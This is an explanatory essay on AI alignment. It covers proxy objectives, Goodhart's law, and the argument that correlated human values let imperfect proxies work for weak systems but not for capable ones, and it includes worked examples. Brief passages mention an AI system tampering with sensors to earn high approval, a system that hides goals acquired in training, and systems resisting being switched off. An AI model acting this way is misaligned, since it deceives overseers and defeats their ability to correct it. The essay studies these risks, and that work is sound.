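# Correlated values and proxy objectives: how much error is safe at a given level of AI capability

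## Proxy objectives, correlated values and capability

A proxy objective is a function that an AI system optimizes in place of what people actually want. Developers use proxies because nobody knows how to write down the true objective. For example, a self-driving car should arrive on time, keep its passengers comfortable and obey traffic law. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, note that many such considerations are hard to measure and must be carefully balanced. Engineers therefore use a simpler objective. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have long asked how much harm this substitution does. Sam Marks argued in 2022 that it does little harm while a system is weak, because the things people value tend to rise and fall together, but that less error is safe as the system becomes more capable.

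Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced the usual formal model in 2020, and Neth restates and criticizes it in *Against Proxy Optimization*. The model represents a state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each valued feature, such as people's health, their leisure, and the honesty of their institutions. The true objective is a function of the whole list and determines how much of one feature is worth giving up for another. The proxy is a function of only some of the features.

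Parents care about what pupils know, whether they stay curious, how they sleep and whether they have friends. An education ministry can't observe most of this, so it judges schools by test scores, a proxy that omits features parents value. Even a ministry that measured all of these features could get the weights wrong, for example by counting them equally when some matter far more than others. Strictly speaking, nobody values a test score for its own sake; the ministry uses it because pupils who know more usually score higher.

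Companies that build language models mostly learn their proxy from data. They show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person prefers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choice. The reward model gives any answer a single score, and the companies then optimize the language model for that score. The score is still a proxy, because it is based on a limited set of comparisons and reflects the oversights of the people who made them.

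Neth gives an example of proxy optimization small enough to compute by hand. The world has two valued features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), and the true objective is their sum. Because resources are limited, a state is attainable only if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20 and neither feature is negative. The proxy counts only happiness. Both features start at 3, and we assume the optimizer leaves beauty unchanged for as long as the budget allows. The optimizer then takes the following path.

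| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True objective |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The proxy improves at every step. The true objective also improves until the slack in the budget runs out, after which each small gain in happiness requires a larger loss of beauty. The net effect depends on the starting point. Neth observes that if both features begin at 2, for a total of 4, pursuing happiness alone still ends at 4.25 and leaves the world slightly better off.

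### Goodhart's law

Economists noticed the general pattern well before computer scientists did. In 1975, Charles Goodhart wrote about British monetary policy that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The catchier version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) credits it to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

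Goodhart's law predicts that as a system optimizes a proxy more strongly, the true objective first improves, then peaks and declines, while the proxy score keeps rising. Overoptimization is optimization past that peak. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a student whose exam results track understanding until the incentives become strong enough to make cheating worthwhile.

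Many imperfect proxies never produce this curve, so error in a proxy doesn't guarantee a collapse. Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial environments (grids, trees, random networks of states), paired true objectives with proxies at varying distances from them, and gradually increased how strongly they optimized the proxy. The true objective rose and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. That percentage depends on the mix of environments, so it doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail.

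Manheim and Garrabrant divide the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law into four types. In the causal type, an intervention disturbs the link between the measure and the goal. In the adversarial type, other agents exploit the measure to pursue their own goals. The regressional and extremal types, which matter most for what follows, require only selection on the measure.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy equals the true objective plus a random error. Whoever picks the option with the highest proxy score picks partly for a high true value and partly for a lucky error, so the true value will usually disappoint. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone: the players will be better than average, and worse than their height suggested. Gao and colleagues write down the size of the shortfall for the case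 where both quantities follow a normal distribution. The expected true gain is the proxy gain multiplied by V/(V + E), where V is the variance of the true objective and E the variance of the error. With equal variances, an answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is worth 2 points in expectation. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure, but it is also mild. Under those assumptions the true objective keeps rising with the proxy, only more slowly, so regressional Goodhart cannot explain a curve that turns down. (The assumptions do real work: El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are.)

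Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection for very high proxy scores leads to conditions unlike the ordinary ones in which the link between proxy and goal was observed. The link may have been a simplification all along, like a straight line fitted to the gentle part of a curve that bends sharply further out. Or the relation itself may change, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can register and its readings stop tracking the damage. Gao and colleagues describe a version in reward models: if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the model learns to reward length, and a system that optimizes against it keeps adding words long after they stop helping. Similarly, at the school, some practice with past papers teaches the subject, but filling the whole timetable with them does not. Gao and colleagues expect this mechanism to account for most of the downturn in their own experiments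 with language models. Demski and Garrabrant stress that the proxy may show no sign of failing under weak optimization, which makes the problem awkward in practice.

### Correlation relative to a set of states

A correlation summarizes how two quantities vary together over some set of states, with some weight on each state. The correlation between test scores and learning, for example, describes a particular collection of schools. A different set of states or different weights can change the size of the correlation or even reverse its sign.

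Laidlaw and colleagues build this into their definition of a proxy. They start from a base policy, meaning the system's behaviour before anyone optimizes it against the proxy. They then compute the correlation coefficient between the proxy and the true objective across the situations the base policy visits and the actions it takes there, weighted by how often they occur. If the coefficient is some positive number r, the proxy is called r-correlated relative to that base policy. One of their tests uses a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars travel among human drivers. The true objective is to keep total commute time low, and the proxy is average speed. Under a standard model of human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained the cars to maximize average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes ended up worse than under the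 base policy.

Their definition allows this because it doesn't limit how far the proxy and true objective can diverge in states the base policy rarely or never visits. Two features can be highly correlated overall and still diverge sharply in a few states. Suppose two valued features are exactly equal in 998 of every 1,000 states, where they vary around zero with a standard deviation of one. In the other 2 states, the first feature is 5 and the second is −5. The correlation across all 1,000 states is about 0.90. A person who sampled a few dozen states would probably conclude that improving the first feature improves the second, and they would be right about nearly every state.

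### Best-of-n selection and KL divergence

How soon a system reaches the rare states depends on optimization pressure, which is how strongly something selects for the proxy. The simplest way to apply this pressure is best-of-n selection, which draws n answers from the base policy, scores each with the proxy, and keeps the highest-scoring one. When n is 1, this is the same as the base policy. Raising n increases the pressure without changing the model, which makes best-of-n convenient for experiments. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

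Researchers usually report pressure as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each answer, take the probability that the optimized policy gives it, divide by the probability that the base policy gives it, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of that logarithm over the answers the optimized policy produces:

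KL = average of log(optimized probability / base probability)

The divergence is zero when the two policies behave identically. A policy that discards the worse half of the base policy's answers produces each remaining answer twice as often, so its divergence is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69 nats.

The conventional figure for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table lists it alongside the made-up two-feature case, in which the first feature is the proxy.

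| n | Conventional KL (nats) | Chance that a rare state is among the n draws | Average second feature in the state kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 2% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 18% | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | almost 100% | −5.0 |

Ten draws give good results on both features. With a hundred, the second feature's average is still far above its base-policy average of about zero, but it is lower than with ten, because the added risk of disaster lowers it more than the wider choice among ordinary states raises it. With ten thousand, the selected state is almost always the disaster. The 0.90 correlation is the same in every row because it is a property of the base policy.

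The KL column uses the conventional formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is only an upper limit on the divergence. In their counterexample, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats however many draws one takes. The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same answer twice. It overstates the divergence in the last row of the table, where the selection nearly always returns states that the base policy reaches once in 500 draws, so the real divergence is close to log 500, or 6.2 nats.

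Nats are also unreliable for comparing different methods, though they are a reasonable scale for comparing different settings of one method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization and overoptimization, so ten nats represent different amounts of pressure in the two methods. Changes unrelated to the proxy also add to the divergence, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour drastically while adding little.

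### Error, capability and the error margin

Discussions of Goodhart's law often run together three quantities that can move independently.

The proxy's error is the gap between the proxy and the true objective. It depends on those two functions and on the states over which one compares them, not on the system's skill. Karwowski and colleagues measure it by treating each objective as a direction in space and taking the angle between the two, which is zero exactly when both rank all policies in the same order. Other possible measures are the average gap over ordinary states and the largest gap in any state. The choice matters because the two features in the made-up case have a tiny average gap but a gap of 10 in the rare states.

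Capability is the range of states a system can find and bring about. It differs from optimization pressure, though the two are easy to confuse. Selecting the highest-scoring of ten thousand answers from a weak model applies heavy optimization pressure, but the selected answer is still one that a weak model could write.

The error margin is the largest error at which optimizing the proxy still serves the true objective, compared with a baseline. The natural baseline is the state of affairs before optimization, which Laidlaw and colleagues also use. One can calculate the margin in Neth's world of happiness and beauty. Let the proxy be happiness plus w times beauty, so that w = 1 is free of error and w = 0 omits beauty. If both features start at 3, the break-even weight is one quarter, because optimizing that proxy leads to happiness of 4 and beauty of 2, for the same total of 6 as at the start.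 A lower weight does net harm. If both features start at 2, even w = 0 is within the margin.

Making the system more capable can widen or narrow the error margin. If the resource budget doubles from 20 to 40 and both features start at 3, the weight on beauty can drop to about 0.04 before the total falls below 6, so the margin widens. If the budget instead stays at 20 but the stronger system learns how to drive beauty down to −10, which no weaker system could do, the margin narrows. With both features starting at 2, the proxy that omits beauty was harmless before, but now it produces a total of about −5.7. The first system gained resources, and the second gained a new way of sacrificing one valued thing for another. A real system that improves will probably gain some of each, so these two cases don't settle whether its error margin will grow or shrink.

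## The case that correlated values make imperfect proxies safe for a time

Marks wrote his argument after a talk in which Dylan Hadfield-Menell presented Goodhart's law as a serious problem for AI alignment. The talk drew on a model he built with Zhuang and their theorem that if a proxy omits a valued feature, an optimizer will drive that feature to its lowest possible value. Marks accepts the theorem but disputes its assumption that the system can vary each valued feature freely within its resource limits.

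He argues instead that many of the things people care about are highly correlated across the states a system can easily bring about, so it is hard to raise one without raising another. A school that can raise test scores only by ordinary means (good teachers, smaller classes, more books) will probably also get pupils who know more and enjoy the subject. Raising two valued things while holding back a third is harder still, and the difficulty grows as more valued things are added.

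Marks uses "hard" to mean that it takes capability. A weak system won't find the ways of raising test scores that leave pupils ignorant and exhausted, but a stronger one might. How strong it has to be depends on the proxy. If the proxy includes most of the features people value, the system has to raise all of those while sacrificing the few it omits, and opportunities to do that are rarer and harder to find.

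At any given level of capability, some proxies are close enough to the true objective that the system can't find the states where the two differ. These proxies are within the error margin, because a system that optimizes one of them will approximately optimize the true objective too. As capability grows, the system learns to separate features it couldn't separate before, so a proxy that used to be close enough may no longer be.

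Marks gives no separate argument that new capability will mostly bring new tradeoffs. In Neth's world of happiness and beauty, a larger budget widened the margin, and only a new way of sacrificing beauty narrowed it. The claim that proxies work for a while is less controversial. Neth, who is generally pessimistic about proxies, agrees that a well-chosen one can be "locally valid", meaning that raising it also raises the true objective close enough to the starting state.

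### Few actions, many features

Marks credits Ben Edelman with an explanation of why valued features are hard to separate. Agents can change the world only through their actions, and they have far fewer actions to choose from than there are features people care about. Each action therefore changes many features at once, and features that the same actions move in the same direction will appear correlated.

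Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, use a model of this kind to study people who respond to a scoring rule, such as drivers who want cheaper insurance. The starting features form a list x, and the effort that the agent puts into each action forms a list a. A conversion matrix M records how much one unit of each action changes each feature:

new features = x + Ma

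If there are fewer actions than features, most combinations of features are out of reach however the agent divides its effort.

A made-up example shows what this means for a proxy. Three valued features start at zero, and the true objective is their sum. The system has one unit of effort to spend on any of the levers it has discovered. The table gives each lever's effect on the features and its score under two proxies and the true objective.

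| Lever | Effect on the three features | Proxy counting the first feature | Proxy counting the first two | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.8, 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| B | 2, −1.5, −1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | 3, 1, −5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |

A system that has found only lever A does well under either proxy, because A raises all three features in fixed proportion. Once the system finds lever B, the proxy that counts only the first feature fails, because B scores 2 against A's 1 but leaves the true objective at −0.5. The proxy that counts the first two features still scores A higher than B. Both proxies fail once the system finds lever C, which raises the first two features by a total of 4 but lowers the uncounted third feature by 5.

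To find the error margin, let the proxy count the first feature fully and give each of the other two a weight of w. With only A available, w can be zero. Once B is available, w must exceed 0.25 for the system to prefer A, and with C it must exceed about 0.36. The true value drops abruptly at that last threshold, from 2.5 at a weight of 0.37 to −1 at 0.36.

This might be hard to foresee from data on ordinary behaviour, as with the rare states in the earlier two-feature case. If people use levers A and B independently before anyone optimizes the proxy, and their use of B varies only a fifth as much as their use of A, the correlation between the first two features is still about 0.74.

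The levers in this example illustrate Marks's argument but can't confirm it, since the harmful ones appear later only by assumption. A fourth lever with effects of (4, 2, 1) would outscore C under both proxies and produce a true value of 7. If the system could instead run A, B and C in reverse as well as forwards, it could move each feature separately, as the theorem assumes.

### Why more features help

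The lever example also assumes that the proxy with two features outlasts the proxy with one. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) presents a model that gives a reason for this. A teacher grades a student on a test and on homework but can't see how the student earned the marks. The student divides a fixed amount of effort among cheating on the test, copying homework answers, and studying, which raises both marks.

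In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's cases, a student is graded on a test and one other piece of work. A unit of studying contributes 2 to each, while a unit of cheating contributes 3 to one and nothing to the other, so cheating is the fastest way to improve either mark alone. They prove that the teacher can still get the student to spend all their effort on studying by balancing how much the two marks count towards the final grade. If marks rise in proportion to effort, the test has to count for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

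If the student gets better at cheating while the benefits of studying stay the same, the range of weights that works narrows, still assuming proportional marks.

| Contribution of one unit of cheating | Weights on the test at which studying pays at least as well |
|---|---|
| 2 | any |
| 3 | 33% to 67% |
| 3.5 | 43% to 57% |
| 4 | exactly 50% |
| more than 4 | none |

This error margin shrinks with capability, like the one Marks describes, and disappears when cheating becomes more than twice as productive as studying. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that beyond this point, no rule that rewards better marks and never penalizes them can induce any studying. Reweighting the same two marks won't help, so the teacher has to observe something new. A learned proxy could run into the same limit. If a capable system can produce all of the proxy's features by undesirable means, weighting those features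 more accurately may not be enough.

Extra features delay exploitation in this model. With five pieces of graded work instead of two, each with its own method of cheating, studying raises five marks at once. Cheating on a single piece has to be more than five times as productive as studying before the student can do better without studying. The advantage that cheating needs grows in proportion to the number of graded pieces, which supports Marks's claim that fuller proxies take more capability to exploit. But the calculation assumes that each trick raises only one mark. A student who can alter the school's records can raise all five together, so for that student the number of pieces makes no difference.

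Shared actions can also make a proxy perform better or worse than its features would suggest. Shavit and colleagues imagine a car insurer that can't observe how defensively its customers drive. A discount for car owners leads people to buy new cars and drive more carefully to protect them, even though owning a car doesn't itself reduce the cost of accidents. A motorcycle licence reduces accident costs because holders understand how motorcyclists behave on the road, but a discount for the licence does harm on balance because learning to ride makes people more reckless. Minivan drivers are safer on average, since many are worried parents, but someone who buys a minivan for the discount drives no better than before. In each case the result depends on what people do to get the discount, so the original correlation predicts it poorly.

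Shavit and colleagues show that the insurer can find a nearly optimal rule without knowing these effects in advance. It tries a series of rules, one more than the number of features it can see, and records the accidents under each. This works because the insurer eventually sees the accidents. People who train an AI system on a proxy for human values have no comparable record of the true objective.

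### The race between capability and value learning

Marks illustrates the practical consequence with two diagrams. Each plots the error margin and the actual gap between the learned proxy and the true objective, both of which fall as capability improves. In the left diagram, the gap shrinks fast enough to stay below the margin, and people remain safe. In the right diagram, the margin drops below the gap, and AI systems go on to destroy much of what people value.

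He expects the gap to close because he assumes future systems will learn their proxies from people, either through direct feedback or by inferring preferences from behaviour. As AI systems become more capable in general, they should also get better at this kind of learning. Other safety work might make the margin fall more slowly. For example, a developer could penalize a system for large side effects, which would discourage it from using some of the levers it has found.

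Marks considers it an open empirical question which diagram is right, and says he has no strong views on many of the facts that would decide it. One is how narrow the margin is at a given level of capability, which he suggests studying in markets, where companies already optimize for profits and customer ratings. Others concern value learning: whether it will keep scaling, whether people will be able to judge how well a system has completed a task, and whether learning algorithms have a useful inductive bias, meaning a built-in tendency to generalize from examples in the intended way.

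He cautions that he uses "error" informally, for any dissimilarity between the proxy and the true objective, without a particular measure in mind. Without a measure, the two lines have no common scale and nobody can plot them.

Whether the proxy succeeds also depends on the standard chosen. Besides the loss relative to the status quo, Neth measures the loss relative to the best attainable state. By this stricter standard, even the harmless case in which happiness and beauty both start at 2 does badly, because a total of 6.64 was attainable. The proxy also falls far short of Marks's standard, which is to approximately optimize the true objective.

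Marks also sets aside every source of misalignment other than a flawed proxy. For example, a system might acquire goals during training that differ from the proxy, or behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions. He grants that someone who takes these problems seriously could consider the margin negative for highly capable systems, meaning that even a perfect proxy wouldn't make them safe.

Value learning doesn't have to improve continuously to stay ahead of AI capability. People could optimize a proxy while it works, stop when results start getting worse, and build a better proxy before continuing. Neth finds this strategy plausible, particularly for public policy, but it requires people to know whether the true objective is rising or falling. That is difficult if the damage takes time to appear or affects features that nobody measures. The strategy also requires an AI system that lets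 people switch it off.

### Objections from readers

One commenter agreed with Marks about the theorem, pointing out that its assumptions guarantee that valued features compete for resources, which they often don't in the real world. Another commenter raised two objections to the rest of his argument.

The first concerns how an optimizer chooses among the states that satisfy its proxy, which include many that people don't want as well as those they do. According to the reader, an optimizer will probably aim for whichever part of the set is easiest to reach and remain in, whether or not people had that part in mind. The levers give the same result. A modest target doesn't help if the harmful route takes the least effort. Suppose the system only has to bring the first feature up to 6, using as little effort as possible. Lever A takes 6 units of effort and brings the true objective to 15. Lever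 C takes 2 units and brings the true objective to −2, so the system chooses C.

Marks could reply that the harmful route is hard for a weak system. If valued features are hard to separate, the easiest way to satisfy a reasonable proxy is to do roughly what people wanted, and an optimizer that looks for the easiest way will do that. The objection is much stronger against capable systems, because more of the harmful routes are easy for them. It therefore doesn't refute Marks's claim about weak systems, provided he is right about what is difficult for them.

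The same reader also argued that the burden of proof is on anyone who expects the good outcome, because people stay safe only if the two lines fall in a particular way, and there are more ways for things to go wrong. Counting possibilities is weak evidence, because nothing suggests that every pair of lines is equally likely, and developers will be trying to produce the safe pair. A better reason to place the burden there is that the proxy has to stay within the margin at every level of capability a system reaches, and a single failure could rule out the good outcome if the damage is irreversible.

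### Whether small errors matter

Marks's argument concerns how much error is tolerable. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds reasons to think the error itself will be small. She looks for gaps in the argument that superhuman AI poses an existential risk, or "x-risk". One gap she identifies is that even if an AI system's values differ from ours, the result may not be disastrous.

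Grace points out that people also differ from one another, and would probably still differ after thinking for as long as they liked. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection went. Human values therefore cover a region, and leaving the long-run future to an AI system whose values fall within it should be no worse, in expectation, than leaving it to some other human. She also describes a larger region of values that incentives can keep in check, much as self-interest stops most malicious people from doing anything terrible. She expects this region to be smaller for more capable creatures, which agrees with Marks's view that the margin shrinks.

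Grace says we don't know how close an AI system's values must be to ours, but she thinks training could plausibly get them close enough. People also seem to learn many of their values from examples, so the differences between people's values may arise in much the same way as an AI system's errors and be of a similar size. More data should reduce those errors further. She makes an exception for a system that secretly acquires other goals in training and pretends to share ours, since its values could be almost anything. Otherwise, she has trouble describing any slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. She asks whether it would really be a disaster if an AI system valued satisfaction a little too much relative to joy.

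In a well-known argument, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, claims that value is fragile. If just one component were left out, such as people's dislike of boredom, the best possible future according to the remaining values might be a single pleasant moment repeated forever. Grace replies that this shows the effect of omitting a component entirely, which is little evidence about the effect of smaller errors. Human faces could be called fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet a website that displays computer-generated faces almost never shows one with a feature missing. A person who writes down human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose, but a system that learns from a large amount of data makes different kinds of errors.

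Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agree that a proxy's errors are harmless if they are small in every state. If the proxy differs from the true objective by at most ε in every state, optimizing it leads to a state at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the proxy can overrate the selected state by at most ε and underrate the best state by at most ε. With a maximum error of 0.1, the loss can't exceed 0.2.

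The errors they worry about don't satisfy that condition. They expect a learned proxy to be nearly perfect in situations that people understand and completely wrong in some others. Suppose an AI system tampers with sensors so that everything appears fine when it isn't. A proxy learned from human approval may give this outcome a very high score. Everyone would presumably object if they knew what had happened, so the error lies far outside the range of ordinary human disagreement. More data of the same kind wouldn't remove it, because a model that predicted people's judgments perfectly would also predict that they approve of what the sensors show.

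This is a serious objection to Grace's claim that training will produce a small error. It matters less for Marks's claim about weak systems, because a system that can't tamper with the sensors can't exploit the proxy's mistake about tampering. But the sensors are like school records that a student might alter. One act of tampering makes every measured feature look good at once, so adding features that people check through the same sensors gives no extra protection.

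Jenner and Treutlein also question the comparison with faces. A face generator produces new faces that resemble those in its training data, and it can do this well without being able to judge every possible image. An optimizer needs a score that stays reliable for anything its search might find. The closest equivalent with faces would be to search for the image that a face-recognition model scores highest. With current models, they note, that image isn't a face. They are concerned with systems that people want to perform better than any human, and there are no examples of that performance to imitate.

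## The case that optimization breaks the correlation

Marks's argument implies that a proxy that omits some of what people value may be acceptable if the system optimizing it is weak. The opposing case starts from the older claim that human value is fragile. Yudkowsky (2009) argued in *Value is Fragile* that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it have a "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morals and metamorals (roughly, the standards by which people revise their morals).

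### What "fragile" means

Value is fragile in Yudkowsky's sense if losing one part of it can make the rest worthless, though he doesn't think every loss would do so. *An even deeper atheism*, a 2024 essay by Carlsmith, collects Yudkowsky's examples of such parts, which include boredom, consciousness and contact with reality. If people lost contact with reality, they might spend their lives in machines that feed them pleasant experiences. A future without consciousness might contain beings that appear to flourish but feel nothing.

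The harm from omitting one feature depends on how the features combine. In Neth's example, the true objective is the sum of happiness and beauty, so driving beauty to zero still leaves a total of 4.25. If the true objective were their product, the same outcome would have a value of zero, although 11 was attainable. Yudkowsky's examples will persuade people who think consciousness multiplies the value of everything else, but will be less persuasive to those who think it adds to that value.

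Grace objected that these examples omit a component entirely, so they are weak evidence about smaller errors. The product version of Neth's world partly supports her, because a smaller error there causes a large loss but not a total one. If the proxy is happiness plus a tenth of beauty, the optimizer keeps 0.86 units of beauty and the product is 3.6, about a third of the best attainable.

Carlsmith points out that Yudkowsky sometimes makes a broader claim, which does cover small errors. Suppose someone began altering an exact, 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness. Yudkowsky expects the value created by an AI system using the altered definition to fall off rapidly. This is the version that conflicts with Marks, because it leaves almost no margin for error for a system that optimizes hard.

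### How extreme the optimization has to be

Extremal Goodhart, taken to its limit, is the closest thing Carlsmith has seen to a formal argument for the broader claim. Once a search goes far enough beyond familiar states, the state with the highest proxy score is expected to be no better than one drawn at random. If a random arrangement of matter and energy is worthless, the state the optimizer chooses is expected to be worthless too.

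A small calculation shows which steps of the argument matter most. Suppose a weak system can choose among 1,000 ordinary states, in which the proxy and the true objective agree exactly. A stronger system can also reach strange states, in which the proxy score may have little to do with true value. In both kinds of state, proxy scores and true values each follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

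| States within reach | Expected top proxy score | Expected true value if the correlation is 0 in strange states | Expected true value if it is 0.5 in strange states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.39 | 2.12 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 0.04 | 2.21 |

If the correlation vanishes in the strange states, the argument works as stated. With 10,000 states in reach, nine out of ten top scorers are strange, and the expected true value is a tenth of the proxy score. If the correlation only falls to 0.5, true value drops by about a third and then starts to recover as the search widens. The argument therefore needs more than a weaker correlation in the strange states. Carlsmith doesn't regard it as airtight, and he says its defenders need to explain more fully when and why the correlation breaks down.

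The argument also requires that someone optimize this hard. Carlsmith attributes to Yudkowsky a picture in which an agent rapidly improves itself, resolves its conflicting motives into one consistent utility function, and rearranges everything within reach to maximize it. In a milder future, a system's goals might saturate, so that a modest share of resources satisfies them and it has little reason to search the extremes. The argument's final step also depends on one's values, since a person who mainly wants to prevent suffering might be content with a random arrangement of matter that contains nobody.

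Carlsmith mainly applies the argument to people. It doesn't require the slightly wrong objective to belong to a machine, so if it works, it should also apply between one human and another. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty today. With enough power, the utilitarian might replace humans with efficient pleasure-producing systems, the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God, and each might consider the other's future a radical loss. The same page quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who explains the present agreement by saying that people judge moral systems by how well they fit the same ordinary cases, so the systems mostly agree on those cases and diverge elsewhere.

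Carlsmith nevertheless thinks a great many humans would produce something far better than a universe of paperclips (the field's stock example of a worthless goal). If he is right, small differences in values don't always ruin the outcome, even under heavy optimization, and the fragility argument holds only within limits that nobody has yet specified. But his judgement is an intuition about futures no one has seen, so it is only weak evidence against the argument.

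Yudkowsky also expects errors in values to outlast other errors. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and it can correct the belief when they fail. But if a system's goals match the intended ones on every training case and diverge elsewhere, it gets no such correction. It could therefore become better at predicting and acting while the error in its goals remains.

### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

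In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) argue that the correlation breaks down because valued features draw on the same limited resources.

In their model, the true objective rises whenever any one feature rises and the others stay the same. A cost function C also rises with every feature, and a state is attainable only if C is at most zero, so the features can't all increase without limit. Each feature also has a lower bound. The proxy omits at least one feature and rises with each of the others. The system moves the world continuously through attainable states, and its proxy score approaches the highest attainable value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell place no other restriction on the route, so their results hold for any optimization algorithm.

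They prove that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound there. If an omitted feature were still above its lower bound, lowering it slightly would free resources without changing the proxy score. The system could then use those resources to increase a feature the proxy counts, which would raise the score, so it would not have settled on that state.

One such step in Neth's world, where 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20, starts from happiness of 4 and beauty of 2. Lowering beauty by 0.1 frees about 0.27 units under that limit, which is enough to raise happiness by 0.024. The true objective falls by 0.076, but the proxy rises by 0.024. The trade gets steadily worse as beauty falls. When happiness is 3.58 and beauty is 3, the marginal rate is 1.5 units of beauty lost per unit of happiness gained. The rate rises to 4 when beauty has fallen to 2, to 9 when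 it has fallen to 1, and to 19 by the time it reaches zero. The optimizer keeps making the trade because the proxy gives no weight to beauty.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The true objective is the sum of these four features, and their squares can add up to at most 100. (This assumes that no feature is negative, so that increasing any of them increases the sum of squares.) Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement quality. In the simulation, the true objective improves at first, levels off and then falls. The same eventually happens with every other pair of features.

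Suppose the website starts with revenue and engagement quality at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16. The best attainable state has all four features at 5, for a total of 20. Optimizing a proxy that adds up only some of the features splits the whole budget equally among those features and leaves the others at zero.

| Features the proxy counts | Final level of each counted feature | Final total |
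|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 20.0 |

From a starting value of 16, optimizing a proxy that counts two features does net harm, while optimizing one that counts three does net good, even though it also drives an omitted feature to its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is therefore compatible with Marks's view that more complete proxies are safer.

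### When the end state is bad

Driving a feature to its minimum isn't always a mistake. In Neth's example, two features, x and y, share a budget of 5, the true objective is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. A unit of y is worth twice as much as a unit of x, so maximizing the proxy, which puts the whole budget into y, also leads to the best attainable state. An argument that proxies are dangerous therefore needs the further premise that minimizing the omitted features is bad.

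Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell supply a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any level of true value, however low, the set of states that meet the resource constraint and reach that level is compact when the features' lower bounds are ignored. For lists of numbers, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its own edges. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either unattainable or worse than the chosen level. Diminishing returns help to satisfy the condition, because each further unit of a feature then adds less value for the resources it uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness holds exactly when proxy optimization can be made arbitrarily harmful by setting the lower bound of an omitted feature low enough.

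The sum of happiness and beauty satisfies Compactness. If beauty could fall to −100, the optimizer would lower it that far, and the total would end up below −95. Happiness would rise by less than 0.08 units, because the budget caps it at 4.32 regardless of beauty.

One of Neth's two criticisms of Compactness is that the condition is too weak to establish actual harm, because the theorem describes what would happen if the bounds were sufficiently low, and real bounds may be higher. For example, if beauty cannot fall below zero, pursuing happiness does harm when happiness and beauty both start at 3 but a little good when both start at 2, yet Compactness holds in both cases.

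He also argues that the condition is too strong, because it excludes every true objective that has a limit to how bad things can get. If value never falls below some floor, then every state that meets the resource constraint has at least that value, and the set of these states extends downward without end. Neth illustrates this by passing the sum of happiness and beauty through an S-shaped function whose output stays between 0 and 1. The function ranks all states as before, so the optimizer still moves from a better state to a worse one when it starts from 3 and 3, but Compactness now fails. Unbounded objectives also cause problems in the theory of decisions under uncertainty, which is another reason not to require them.

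Neth proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, requires that in every attainable state where the true objective is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Together with the theorem, this implies that a proxy's optimum is never the true optimum. Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing features to people bargaining over a fixed pot of resources. A good settlement would give something to at least one person who was absent from the negotiation.

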